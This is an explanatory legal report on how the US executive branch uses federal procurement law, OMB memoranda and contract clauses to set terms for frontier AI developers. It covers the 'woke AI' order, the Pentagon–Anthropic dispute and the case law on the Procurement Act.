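# How the US executive branch uses procurement and related powers to set terms for frontier AI

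## How the US government buys AI and who sets the terms

Federal AI procurement is how US government agencies buy AI systems and set the terms of supply. Since 2025, those terms have become one of the executive branch's main means of shaping frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A contract can set what the government may use a model for, how the model should handle political questions, and what the developer must disclose. The executive branch also has powers under laws on defense production, exports and supply chain security, some of which apply to companies that sell nothing to the government. According to a law-firm note on Mondaq, a legal news site, the White House's AI orders of September 2026 show a continued preference for executive action over new legislation. The terms the government can set therefore depend heavily on what existing law lets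 the President do.

### Customer, regulator and commander

The executive branch deals with AI developers in three capacities. As a customer, it chooses products and negotiates terms. As a regulator, it tells companies what they may make, sell or export, whether or not they do business with the government, but it needs authority from a statute to do so. In the military, the President, as commander in chief, and the Secretary of Defense decide how the armed forces use the tools they have.

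The government's own rules distinguish buying AI from regulating it. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issues memoranda that tell agencies how to carry out a statute or presidential order. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum from OMB's director, sets conditions for the language models that agencies buy. It expressly excludes regulation of AI use outside government, assessments of an AI product made because its provider is the target of an enforcement or national security action, and the writing of testing standards for general use.

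The government's role as a buyer is harder to separate from its role as a military commander. On January 9, 2026, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth instructed his department to write "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. This term lets the government use a system for any lawful purpose, even one the developer's usage policy forbids. It is a condition of purchase, but Hegseth's reason for it was military, since he held that no supplier should have a veto over the armed forces. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, refused to lift two of its limits, and the dispute reached federal court. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose whichever AI vendor it likes and that courts owe the government deference on national security. She still ruled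 against most of the measures the government had taken against the company.

The department in that case goes by two names. President Trump's Executive Order 14347 of September 5, 2025 (Federal Register, *Restoring the United States Department of War*, 2025) authorized "Department of War" as a secondary title for the Department of Defense in correspondence, ceremonies and other non-statutory documents. The order keeps the names in statutes in force until a law changes them. The House passed a defense bill with the new name on July 22, 2026 (AP, *House votes for Department of War renaming*, 2026), but Congress was still negotiating the final text on November 28 (Huber, *Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal. Who's Checking the Strategy?*, 2026). So a statute may give a power to the "Secretary of Defense" while the letter invoking it is on Department of War letterhead. "The Pentagon" refers to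 the department under either name.

In a second change of vocabulary, the President told agencies on September 29, 2026 to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" in most official papers, including purchasing documents. According to a note on Mondaq, the new term for now covers the same technologies as the statutory definition of AI, so a company that searches federal solicitations only for "AI" may miss some.

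### What Congress supplies

Agencies can spend only what Congress gives them. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026), a draft bill for fiscal 2027, opens with the usual wording that its sums are "appropriated, out of any money in the Treasury not otherwise appropriated." MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reports that the administration asked for $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure. The request was part of a $350 billion package meant for reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass spending with a simple majority. House appropriators called that funding strategy "risky and uncoordinated."

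Congress also writes the purchasing statutes. The Procurement Act of 1949 lets the President set policies for economical and efficient federal purchasing, and other statutes govern competition among bidders. Congress usually sets rules on military AI through the yearly National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). The President directs the agencies that do the buying, within the limits of these laws. He usually does so by executive order, a signed directive that binds federal agencies only as far as the Constitution or a statute gives him the power.

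### From presidential order to subcontractor

A language model bought by the Department of Energy is a good example because its paperwork covers every level from the White House to the smallest supplier.

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government," on July 23, 2025. The order set two principles for the language models that agencies buy, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, and directed OMB to issue guidance. It binds agencies but places no direct duty on developers. Any president can revoke it with another order, and Congress can override it by statute.

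OMB responded on December 11, 2025 with Vought's memorandum, M-26-04. It binds executive departments, military departments, independent establishments and wholly owned government corporations. From that date, every solicitation or order for a language model had to include terms on the two principles, and agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies. National security systems, such as those used for intelligence work or to command forces, are exempt, though Vought encouraged agencies to apply the requirement to them where practicable. OMB's director can revise the memorandum, which otherwise lapses after two years.

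The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) sets common rules for federal contracts, which agencies extend with their own supplements. An interagency body, the FAR Council, maintains it, so a new FAR clause could bind contracting offices across the government at once. OMB instead left AI contract terms to each agency. Federal News Network's *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI* (2026) reported that in October 2026 outside experts were still pressing the Council for AI standards, and that no federal acquisition rule covered even agencies' own use of AI in judging bids.

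Formal rulemaking is slow, but agencies can act faster through a class deviation, a standing permission to depart from the regulation across a whole group of contracts. A March 26, 2026 executive order on contractors' diversity programs, though unrelated to AI, shows the speed. National Law Review's *Plaintiffs Voluntarily Dismiss Challenge to EO 14398* reports that about three weeks after the order, the FAR Council issued guidance directing agencies to adopt a new clause by class deviation, and that the clause extends to subcontracts.

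The General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, took the same route with a clause on safeguarding government data in language models. The clause applies to new GSA solicitations from October 19, 2026, while the formal rulemaking continues separately (Legal 500, *GSA Finalizes New AI Contract Clause*, 2026). GSA published drafts in March and June, and the final text includes changes that industry groups requested (Robles, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*, 2026). Companies had more say during drafting than they are likely to have once a solicitation is out.

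The Department of Energy used a lower-level instrument, an acquisition letter, for its own purchases. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Department of Energy, 2026), dated May 8, gives instructions to the department's contracting officers, who sign and administer its contracts. The senior procurement executives who issued the letter can replace or cancel it. It covers purchases in which AI is a predominant function but for now excludes management and operating contracts, a considerable gap because outside organizations run most of Energy's national laboratories under such contracts. The Pentagon issued its guidance later still. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reported on October 23 that the Pentagon's contracting policy office had sent acquisition leaders a memo on the same two principles.

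Before the Department of Energy asks for bids, the office that wants the model has to assess its likely impact. A high-impact system needs written concurrence from the department's chief AI officer, a legal review and cybersecurity approval before the department awards the contract. The contracting officer then issues the solicitation, which describes the intended use, the accuracy the department expects and the bias testing it wants. Developers can decline to bid or ask for changes to the terms. The contracting officer has some freedom to make changes, but cannot alone drop a clause that the acquisition letter makes mandatory.

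Once a company signs the contract, it is legally bound to follow the rule. The Department of Energy's clause makes compliance a condition of payment. If a contractor does not comply, the department can send a written notice, allow time for correction, and then withhold payment, suspend particular functions of the system or pursue termination. Neither side can generally change the clause alone. Revoking the executive order would not by itself remove the clause from existing contracts, which is one reason a policy written into contracts can outlast the President who ordered it, at least until those contracts expire.

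The last step is the flow-down, a term that the main contractor must also impose on its own suppliers. The Department of Energy's clause goes into subcontracts at all tiers, with the contractor's representatives taking the place of the contracting officer. A model developer can be at the end of this chain without having signed anything with the government. It owes its duties to the company above it and has to bargain with that same company.

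### Contracts, other transactions and resellers

The process described above applies to a standard FAR contract, where the FAR and its supplements supply most of the clauses. An "other transaction" agreement is largely outside the FAR. Congress created these agreements so that agencies could work with companies that avoid ordinary government contracting, and the Pentagon's authority to use them for prototype projects comes from 10 U.S.C. 4022. The agency and the company negotiate most of the terms, so a standard clause applies only if they include it. This makes it easier for a developer to refuse a condition and for a department to create a new one.

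When an agency buys AI through a cloud platform or other reseller, the reseller usually holds its own FAR contract and is bound by all of its clauses. How far those clauses also bind the developer depends on the flow-down terms and on the private agreement between the two companies. Vought conceded that what an agency can learn about a model bought from a third party depends on the developer's willingness to cooperate through the distributor. Agencies do not need to buy models released under a free open-source license. OMB does not require its contract terms for these models but asks agencies to check them before use.

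The government has obtained Anthropic's models through several of these routes at once. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon had used a version of Claude for national security work through partner platforms since March 2025, and the partners, rather than the Pentagon, agreed to Anthropic's usage policy. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. In August, GSA and Anthropic announced another agreement, to supply all three branches of government. Defense contractors meanwhile built Claude into their own products. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its usage policy on the Pentagon's systems and could not see directly how the Pentagon used the model, so the limits existed only as contract terms.

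### Acting with, without and against Congress

The standard account of how far a President can go without Congress comes from a 1952 Supreme Court case. During the Korean War, Harry Truman feared that a strike would hold up steel production and ordered his Secretary of Commerce to take control of the mills. He could instead have used the Taft–Hartley Act of 1947, which, as Teaching American History's *Youngstown Sheet and Tube Co. v. Sawyer* explains, allowed him to order the workers back for eighty days. The Court held the seizure unconstitutional because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him authority for it.

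Justice Robert Jackson agreed with the result but wrote separately to sort presidential acts by their relation to Congress. The President's power is greatest when he acts with Congress's authorization. When Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, he acts in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight," where his authority is uncertain. His power is weakest when he acts against the express or implied will of Congress. The Robert H. Jackson Center's *The Three-Part Framework, Jackson's Youngstown Opinion* quotes Jackson's warning that courts should be cautious about a claim to power "at once so conclusive and preclusive" because the balance of the constitutional system is at stake.

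In October 2026, the executive branch issued orders excluding the Chinese developer DeepSeek from federal purchases. The orders rest on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), which Congress passed to let officials shut out risky technology suppliers (Crowell & Moring, *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI*, 2026).

Six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, pledging internal controls, independent audits and board oversight for frontier models. No statute requires such a pledge or forbids the President to seek one, so the accord falls in what Justice Jackson called the "zone of twilight" of presidential power. It is still an easy case legally, because the accord carries no penalties and a President needs little legal power to ask for a promise.

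The nearest example of action against the will of Congress is Hegseth's announcement on February 27 that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He relied on 10 U.S.C. 3252 (section 3252), a supply chain statute that lets him exclude a source from purchases for national security systems. Judge Lin found nothing in the statute to support a ban on all commercial dealings, so the ban violated the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute for judging agency action. She held that it also violated the First Amendment, because it retaliated against the company for its speech, and the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process. She rejected Anthropic's separate claim, based on *Youngstown*, that the President had no authority to order every agency to stop using Claude, because the company had not shown that he clearly exceeded his constitutional powers.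 The Hegseth ban fits the description of Jackson's third category well enough, but no court has yet decided an AI purchasing dispute on that basis.

### The powers compared

The table lists the powers the executive branch has used, or threatened to use, to influence frontier AI developers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the last row, is the Commerce Department unit that tests frontier models with their developers' agreement.

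| Power | Legal source | Whom it binds | Does it reach products the government does not buy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions on purchases | Procurement Act of 1949, applied through executive orders, OMB memoranda and contract clauses | Agencies; contractors and subcontractors once they sign | Not directly, though a developer may choose to change its commercial model as well |
| "Any lawful use" terms | The Pentagon's authority over its own contracts | Companies that accept the term | No |
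| Section 3252 exclusion | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | Pentagon buyers, and contractors supplying national security systems | Only items that contractors supply for those systems |
| FASCSA exclusion | 41 U.S.C. 4713 and orders under the 2018 act | Agencies and their contractors | In part: contractors must check their own supply chains |
| Priority orders and demands for information | Defense Production Act of 1950 | Companies in US industry, whether or not they sell to the government | Yes |
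| Export controls | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Exporters of controlled chips, software and technology | Yes |
| Voluntary testing and safety pledges | Company consent, through CAISI agreements and White House accords | Nobody by force of statute; companies that agree take part | Yes, as far as the company agrees |

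## How far the Procurement Act lets the President set conditions

The Procurement Act of 1949 sets out the President's power over federal purchasing in two sentences, found in section 121(a) of Title 40 of the U.S. Code. The first lets the President "prescribe policies and directives that the President considers necessary to carry out this subtitle." The second requires that those policies "be consistent with this subtitle." Section 101 of the same title defines the subtitle's purpose as providing "an economical and efficient system" for purchasing and related work, including contracting, inspection and "setting specifications."

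The Act does not list the conditions a President may attach to a contract or specify how closely a condition must serve economy and efficiency. Courts have decided these questions, mostly in disputes over labor policy. Their rulings are the best available guide to what a President could require of an AI developer that wants federal business.

### From purchasing to workplace policy

The leading case is the D.C. Circuit's *American Federation of Labor and Congress of Industrial Organizations v. Kahn* (1979). The opinion traces the Act to the Hoover Commission, which wanted a central purchasing agency inside the President's office. Congress thought that office was too small and made GSA an independent agency. To keep GSA under presidential direction, Congress added what is now section 121(a), so that the President's directives would "govern not merely guide."

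Presidents soon used the power to influence how contractors ran their businesses. From 1953 to 1964, the Procurement Act was the only statute that could have supported the presidential orders that barred contractors from discriminating. In 1971 the Third Circuit upheld the "Philadelphia Plan," which made bidders on federally funded construction around Philadelphia set goals for hiring minority workers. The court reasoned that contractors who shut out minority workers draw on a smaller pool of labor, which over time raises the government's costs and delays its projects.

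*Kahn* tested a much broader program. In November 1978 President Jimmy Carter ordered the Council on Wage and Price Stability to set voluntary anti-inflation standards for the whole economy. Pay was to rise by no more than 7 percent a year, and companies were to raise prices more slowly than they recently had. The standards were voluntary, but a company with a federal contract above $5 million had to certify that it complied. If the Council found that it had not, the agency could end the contract and the company could lose its eligibility for future ones. The same rule applied to subcontractors hired directly by the main contractor if their contracts exceeded $5 million. Officials expected the program to cover about $50 billion of federal purchasing, or 65 to 70 percent of the total.

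Labor unions sued, and a trial judge blocked the program. The D.C. Circuit reversed by six votes to three. Chief Judge J. Skelly Wright wrote that any order under the Act must accord with economy and efficiency, which he read broadly to cover the price, quality, suitability and availability of what the government buys. He found a "sufficiently close nexus" between those goals and Carter's program.

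Wright gave two answers to the objection that agencies would sometimes have to reject the lowest bidder. First, the government negotiates many of its contracts, including nearly all military ones, so limits on price increases would hold down its costs directly. Second, if the program slowed inflation across the economy, the government would pay less in the future. He added that the ruling did not "write a blank check for the President." Two judges in the majority wrote separately to stress how narrow they thought it was.

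Judge George MacKinnon, dissenting, thought Congress had been "cleaning out the government's house" in 1949 and was not trying to manage the national economy. He would have allowed presidential policies with an "actual and logical relationship" to purchasing and property management. He considered Carter's order legislation, and thought that if the Act did authorize it, Congress had unconstitutionally given away its own power.

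Wright's second answer matters most for AI. If a President can count economy-wide savings from lower inflation, he might also count economy-wide savings from fewer AI accidents. Wright insisted on a link to likely savings for the government, but *Kahn* does not otherwise settle how far this reasoning can extend.

### When another statute gets in the way

President Bill Clinton's order of March 8, 1995 told agencies not to award contracts above $100,000 to employers that permanently replaced lawfully striking workers. His stated reason was that replacing strikers prolongs disputes and loses experienced staff, which makes contractors less reliable. The Justice Department advised that it knew of no specific provision of the Procurement Act inconsistent with the order, and that every court to consider the President's power under the Act had read that power broadly.

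In *Chamber of Commerce of U.S. v. Reich* (1996), the D.C. Circuit still rejected the order, relying on a different statute, the National Labor Relations Act, which leaves employers free to hire permanent replacements during a strike over pay or conditions. The court also dismissed the government's argument that judges had no authority to review the order.

The government asked for a rehearing, citing a section of the Procurement Act that made its powers "paramount" to those under other laws. The D.C. Circuit denied the request in May 1996 in *Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America v. Reich*. Judge Laurence Silberman called the government's reading "quite far-fetched," since it would let a President issue purchasing orders as though no other statute existed. He concluded that Congress had meant only to override earlier procurement laws. He also explained why Carter's order had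 survived when Clinton's did not. Carter's wage standards affected union bargaining only incidentally, because they covered every contractor, unionized or not, while Clinton's order was aimed solely at collective bargaining.

Congress had already considered the same policy in a 1993 bill to outlaw permanent replacements, which failed in the Senate. On the day Clinton issued the order, a member introduced a bill to nullify it, with 29 cosponsors from both parties, according to the House Committee on Economic and Educational Opportunities' *House Report 104-163*.

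President George W. Bush had more success with a smaller requirement. His order of February 2001 required contractors to post notices telling employees that they could not be forced to join a union or to pay dues for activities unrelated to representing them. Bush justified the order on the ground that workers who know their rights are more productive, which makes federal contracts cheaper to complete. In the D.C. Circuit's *UAW–Labor Employment and Training Corporation v. Chao* (2003), Judge Stephen Williams conceded that this link "may seem attenuated," and that one could argue "with a straight face" that the notices would have no effect or the opposite effect. He upheld the order because *Kahn*'s "lenient standards" required no more.

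The unions also argued that labor law did not allow the government to require the notices. Williams disagreed because the National Labor Relations Board had already decided that the labor act did not prohibit an employer from staying silent about these rights, and the unions had not shown that the act protected that silence. The act therefore left the government free to require the notices by contract. Judge Judith Rogers dissented, arguing that the order took away from the Board a decision that Congress had given it.

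Under these cases, the link to efficiency is easy to show in the D.C. Circuit, and the greater risk to an order is that it conflicts with another statute. The Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Authority to Impose Requirements on Federal Contractors* reaches a similar view, and notes that even an "attenuated link" may be enough. This favors the President on AI, because Congress has barely legislated on the subject and an order would have few statutes to conflict with.

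A later president can revoke a condition even if a court has upheld it. According to the Department of Labor, the first President Bush issued a version of the notice order in 1992, Clinton revoked it in 1993, and the second President Bush brought it back in 2001.

### The split over vaccines and wages

Courts outside Washington have been less willing to defer. On September 9, 2021, President Joe Biden ordered agencies to add a COVID-19 safety clause to their contracts. The clause bound contractors to follow a federal task force's guidance, including any changes made while their contracts lasted. The guidance soon required contractors to have their workers vaccinated. The acting budget director determined that vaccination would reduce absenteeism and labor costs. The FAR Council then urged agencies to adopt the clause by deviation, as GSA has since done with its AI data clause.

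Several states sued because state bodies such as public universities are federal contractors. In the Fifth Circuit's *State of Louisiana v. Biden* (2022), the states argued that the government's reading of the Act had "no limiting principle." The government replied that the close-nexus test was the limit. By two votes to one, the court kept the mandate blocked for Louisiana, Indiana and Mississippi. The law firm Proskauer notes that the injunction did not cover private contractors in those states.

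The Sixth and Eleventh Circuits also ruled against the mandate in 2022, at the preliminary injunction stage. The Ninth Circuit upheld it in *Mayes v. Biden* in 2023, but vacated that decision as moot the same year, after Biden withdrew the mandate. A vacated decision no longer binds lower courts, though judges may still find its reasoning useful. The Fifth Circuit cited *Mayes* in a later case.

That later case concerned an order Biden issued in April 2021, which required a $15 minimum wage for people working on or in connection with federal contracts. The Tenth Circuit declined to block the order in *Bradford v. U.S. Department of Labor* (2024). The Ninth Circuit held in *Nebraska v. Su* (2024) that the order exceeded the President's authority. The Fifth Circuit upheld it in *State of Texas v. Trump* (2025), which bears Trump's name because he had taken office by then, and reversed an injunction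 that three states had won. Trump revoked the order in March 2025, so these rulings now matter for their interpretation of the Act.

| Appeals court | Contractor vaccine mandate | Contractor minimum wage |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth Circuit | Against the order, 2022 | For the order, 2025 |
| Sixth Circuit | Against the order, 2022 | — |
| Ninth Circuit | For the order, 2023 (vacated as moot) | Against the order, 2024 |
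| Tenth Circuit | — | For the order, 2024 |
| Eleventh Circuit | Against the order, 2022 | — |

The Fifth and Ninth Circuits appear on both sides, so the courts cannot simply be ranked from friendly to hostile. The split is partly due to a disagreement about section 101. The Sixth, Ninth and Eleventh Circuits have treated its reference to an economical and efficient system as a statement of purpose that does not itself give the President authority. On that reading, he must point to another provision of the Act that his order carries out, and a general promise of efficiency is not enough.

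The Fifth Circuit rejected that reading in the wage case. Judge Irma Carrillo Ramirez noted that section 121(a) lets the President carry out "this subtitle," and that Congress expressly made section 101 part of the subtitle. In her reading, the President must consider the policy necessary to carry out at least one provision of the subtitle, a judgment left to him, and the policy must also be compatible with the subtitle, which a court decides for itself.

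On the second requirement, Ramirez found that other appeals courts use two tests. The D.C. Circuit asks whether an order has a sufficiently close nexus to efficiency and economy in purchasing, while the Fourth Circuit has asked whether it reasonably relates to them. She did not choose between the tests because the wage order passed both. Biden had said that better pay would improve the quality of work, reduce absenteeism and turnover, and lower the cost of training and supervision, all of which bear directly on the services the government was buying.

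### Does the major questions doctrine bind a purchaser?

The other source of disagreement is the major questions doctrine, a rule for reading statutes. It requires Congress to speak clearly when it gives an agency "powers of vast economic and political significance" (quoted by the law firm Morrison Foerster, 2022). A vague or general grant of power is therefore not enough to support a very large policy. The Procurement Act grants power in very general terms, so whether the doctrine applies can decide a case.

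The Fifth Circuit applied the major questions doctrine to the vaccine mandate for federal contractors. Judge Kurt Engelhardt wrote that upholding the mandate would ratify an "enormous and transformative expansion" of the President's power under the Act, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fifth Circuit Blocks Biden’s Contractor Vaccine Mandate* (2022). The National Law Review reported that the majority distinguished the mandate from earlier orders, such as one on paid sick leave, because it thought those orders governed employers' conduct while the mandate governed employees' own healthcare decisions. Judge James Graves dissented and called the use of the doctrine "misplaced."

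Courts disagree about whether the major questions doctrine covers presidents. The doctrine is usually stated in terms of agencies, partly because unelected officials should not make major policy on weak legal authority. The Ninth Circuit relied on this distinction in *Mayes*, reasoning that the President answers to voters. The Fifth Circuit took the opposite view, as the ABA Journal's *'Major questions' doctrine applies to presidential authority* reported. Its position has some force because the doctrine also protects Congress's role in making law, and a President can take over that role as easily as an agency can.

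Judges also disagree about whether setting contract terms is an exercise of regulatory power. One view is that a purchasing condition is an ordinary business decision, so the doctrine does not apply. The government, like any large company, can tell its suppliers what it expects of them, and companies that dislike the terms can sell to someone else. In *Kahn*, Wright quoted a Supreme Court decision under which the government may "fix the terms and conditions upon which it will make needed purchases."

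The government is such a large buyer that its purchasing conditions can work like regulation. The vaccine mandate would have covered about one-fifth of the country's employees, and many companies cannot afford to give up federal work. In *Reich* and *Chao*, the D.C. Circuit treated government-wide conditions as regulation, though only in deciding whether they conflicted with labor law. Whether a condition counts as purchasing or regulation probably depends on what it covers. A term about the product looks like purchasing, but courts have better reason to ask whether Congress approved a term about the supplier's conduct everywhere else, which looks more like regulation.

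Silence from Congress therefore helps the President under the D.C. Circuit's cases, because his order has no other statute to violate, but hurts him under the major questions doctrine, because nobody can point to a clear grant of power. A court would also have to decide whether AI safety rules are "major". Frontier developers employ relatively few people, unlike the employers in the vaccine case, but their products matter a great deal to the economy.

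These rulings concern what the Procurement Act allows. The government relied only on statute in *Kahn*, which is why Wright thought *Youngstown* raised a different question. In the wage case, the Fifth Circuit expressly left the President's constitutional powers out of its analysis. A future administration could claim broader power under the Constitution, but these cases would give that claim little support.

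### One safety-testing order in three versions

Suppose a President orders agencies to buy language models only from developers that test for dangerous capabilities, such as helping with cyberattacks, and report the results. How likely the order is to survive a legal challenge depends on which models it covers and who has to act. The assessment that follows is an inference from decided cases about quite different subjects.

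A requirement to test the model delivered to the government is the legally safest kind of condition. An agency that buys a model has an interest in whether it works as promised and whether it could damage the agency's own systems. Quality and suitability are part of economy and efficiency as *Kahn* defined them, and section 101 mentions both inspection and setting specifications. Testing would raise the price, but the government often pays more for a product that meets a higher standard.

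This version should also survive the narrower reading of section 101. As *Kahn* notes, the 1949 Act told contracting officers to choose the bid "most advantageous to the Government, price and other factors considered." The President would be carrying out that rule for awarding contracts and would not need to rely on the statement of purpose. Even MacKinnon's dissent accepted that agencies could consider a product's quality and its suitability for government use. The major questions doctrine is a weak objection to the government inspecting the products it buys.

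Careless drafting could still cause trouble. The vaccine clause bound contractors to guidance that officials could rewrite at any time, and a clause requiring "all current and future federal safety tests" would invite the same complaint. Naming the tests in the solicitation and providing a procedure for changing them would be safer. The President would also have to comply with other purchasing statutes, such as those on competition. A test of a model's political opinions, the concern of the "unbiased AI" order, also raises First Amendment questions that a test for cyberattack skills mostly avoids.

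**Testing every model the supplier releases.** This condition would require the developer to test even models the government never buys. The President could argue that a developer with poor safety practices is an unreliable supplier, because a serious accident with one of its commercial models could interrupt service to agencies or expose systems that all its models share. The D.C. Circuit might well accept this argument, because Carter's standards applied to a contractor's pay and prices generally, and Bush's notices had to go up at all of a contractor's facilities.

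Other courts would probably be harder to persuade. The wage order that the Fifth Circuit upheld covered only people working on or in connection with federal contracts, so it was more closely tied to what the government was buying. The Ninth Circuit matters most in practice, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all headquartered in California. While *Nebraska v. Su* stands, a President defending this version there would have to identify a provision other than section 101, and it is hard to see which one calls for tests on products the government does not want. He would also have to explain why the order was not a general AI safety law for any company that sells to the government.

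The President has one argument that was unavailable for vaccines. The order would govern what the company does with its own products, so the Fifth Circuit's concern about individuals' private decisions would not arise. He could strengthen his case by covering only models that share weights (the learned numerical values that determine a model's behavior), security systems or staff with the one the government uses, and by publishing findings on how failures elsewhere would raise federal costs. With those changes, this version of the order is defensible, but the outcome would still depend heavily on where a developer sued.

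The two versions of the order may differ little in practice. If a developer sells the government the same underlying model it sells to everyone else, testing the government's copy reveals much of what testing the commercial one would. The broader order adds most when the government's copy has different safeguards, or when no agency buys a company's most capable model.

**A duty on the supplier's other customers.** In the third version, a hospital or bank that uses the developer's model would have to test it and report problems, even if it has no federal contract. This is by far the weakest version. *Kahn* defended purchasing conditions partly on the ground that companies wanting federal business must meet the government's terms and "others need not." Customers with no federal contract have not agreed to those terms, and the Procurement Act gives the President no general power to command them.

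The President could try to impose the duty indirectly by requiring the developer to write it into its commercial contracts. The government's clause would then bind only a company that had signed with it, but the burden would still fall on that company's customers. Unlike the subcontractors covered in *Kahn*, a hospital using a chatbot for its own patients is not helping to perform a government contract.

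The best available defense adapts *Kahn*'s argument about inflation to say that fewer AI accidents across the economy would eventually save the government money. But the same argument would support almost any rule for any industry that sells to the government, and Wright said he was not writing the President a blank check. A court that applied the major questions doctrine would easily reject it, and one that did not could still find the link to purchasing too weak. A President who wants to impose duties on a developer's private customers would need a different statute, probably a new one.

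## How an executive order becomes a contract clause for language models

Most of the AI contract terms that officials wrote in 2025 and 2026 set conditions on the product the government buys, which is the safest use of the Procurement Act. One set of terms, on political neutrality, comes from Executive Order 14319, the "woke AI" order. The other is GSA's clause on language models. In its first draft, GSA claimed a right to use suppliers' AI for any lawful purpose, but the final text deals mainly with government data. For both sets, officials well below the President worked out most of what a supplier has to do.

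### The general rules of April 2025

On April 3, 2025, OMB issued two memoranda with general rules for federal AI, partly to carry out statutes of 2020 and 2022. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), or M-25-21, covers how agencies use AI, and M-25-22 covers how they buy it. Under M-25-22, agencies should avoid dependence on a single vendor and consider requiring new disclosures when a vendor adds AI features to a product already under contract. The White House (2025) presented the memoranda as a remedy for slow adoption, which Greg Barbaccia of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer blamed largely on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes."

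*The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler 2025) describes OMB's AI memoranda as "intermediate instruments" for converting high-level principles into structures and procedures. Agencies then write their own rules. GSA signed an AI directive on March 11, 2026, the deadline in M-26-04, OMB's memorandum on unbiased AI (GSA 2026). The directive runs until March 30, 2029, more than a year after M-26-04 is due to expire.

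### From Executive Order 14319 to the Pentagon's templates

Vought quotes the order's two short principles in M-26-04. Under truth-seeking, a language model must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity," and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under ideological neutrality, it must be a nonpartisan tool that does not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas." Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into its outputs unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

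Vought turned the principles into a list of documents. When an agency asks for bids on a language model, it must request at least:

- the acceptable use policy, in which the developer sets out appropriate and inappropriate uses;
- a model, system or data card, which typically summarizes the training process, known risks and test scores;
- guides or tutorials for users;
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles, which can be as simple as an email inbox.

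If the intended use calls for it, an agency can ask for more information, including details of system prompts (standing instructions that shape every answer), content filters, the methods and results of the vendor's bias tests, any training done abroad, and any changes made to satisfy a foreign regulator. Vought suggested that public-facing chatbots may need this extra scrutiny. For a tool that summarizes cybersecurity incidents, he thought truth-seeking would probably matter more than neutrality. He also told agencies to avoid, where practicable, demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights.

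A reseller may depend on the developer for much of this information, but an agency can still ask the reseller to disclose any filters, system prompts or further training it has applied to the model. Agencies must also request information about models embedded in other software, so a developer cannot avoid the questions by selling through someone else's product.

The schedule is slower for contracts signed before the memorandum. Agencies should add the terms to these contracts where practicable, and at the latest before using an option to extend them. A developer with a 2025 contract may therefore first encounter the neutrality terms when its contract is up for extension.

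The memorandum exempts national security systems, which include many of the Pentagon's most consequential uses of AI. Vought pointed to other policies for those systems, including the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons. For its remaining purchases, the Pentagon produced templates on October 20, 2026, seven months after the deadline for updating policies. The Vanguard USA (2026), relying on DefenseScoop's reporting, describes three attachments to a memo by John Tenaglia, who heads the Pentagon's contracting policy office. The office that wants the AI uses the first to choose which disclosures to seek. The second supplies language for the solicitation, and the third supplies terms for the contract's statement of work. Press accounts do not make clear whether the guidance also covers national security systems.

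MeriTalk reports that the guidance gives contractors 15 business days to respond to a written notice about an output that may break the rules. That is enough time to investigate one answer if the notice includes the full prompt, the model version and the settings. Without those details, the investigation is much harder because the same model can give different answers to the same question. The guidance also covers subcontractors that help supply the AI. Tenaglia called compliance mandatory but let Pentagon components adapt the wording to the complexity and risk of each purchase, so two military buyers may enforce the same principles quite differently.

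### Why "material to payment" matters

Vought told agencies to identify the relevant requirements as material to a vendor's eligibility and payment. One purpose is to make it easier to terminate a contract for default when a vendor refuses to correct a problem. Under ordinary contract law, a party usually needs a serious breach to end a contract, and the "material" label helps the government argue that a neutrality violation is serious.

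It also increases the risk under the False Claims Act, the main federal law against defrauding the government. A company that knowingly submits a false claim for payment can owe three times the government's losses, plus penalties. The falsehood must be material, and in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016) the Supreme Court held that calling a requirement a condition of payment is relevant to materiality but does not settle it. Courts also consider whether the government refuses to pay over similar failures. If agencies keep paying for models they know to be slanted, the label will be much weaker evidence of materiality.

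A slanted answer alone is poor evidence of fraud, because the company may not have known about it and the standard is vague. A vendor takes a greater risk if it reports bias-test results it knows are wrong and then sends an invoice, because the government can then point to a specific false statement. Companies therefore have good reason to describe their tests cautiously and promise little about the results.

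### GSA's March draft and the response

GSA's central role in purchasing lets it write terms that reach many agencies at once. In August 2025, it added Claude, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT to its Multiple Award Schedule, a catalog of contracts that agencies can order from, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic, Google and OpenAI land GSA contract for governmentwide use*. On March 6, 2026, it released a proposed AI clause for the Schedule, GSAR 552.239-7001. GovWin's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) reports that GSA soon postponed the clause to a later update and extended the comment period to April 3.

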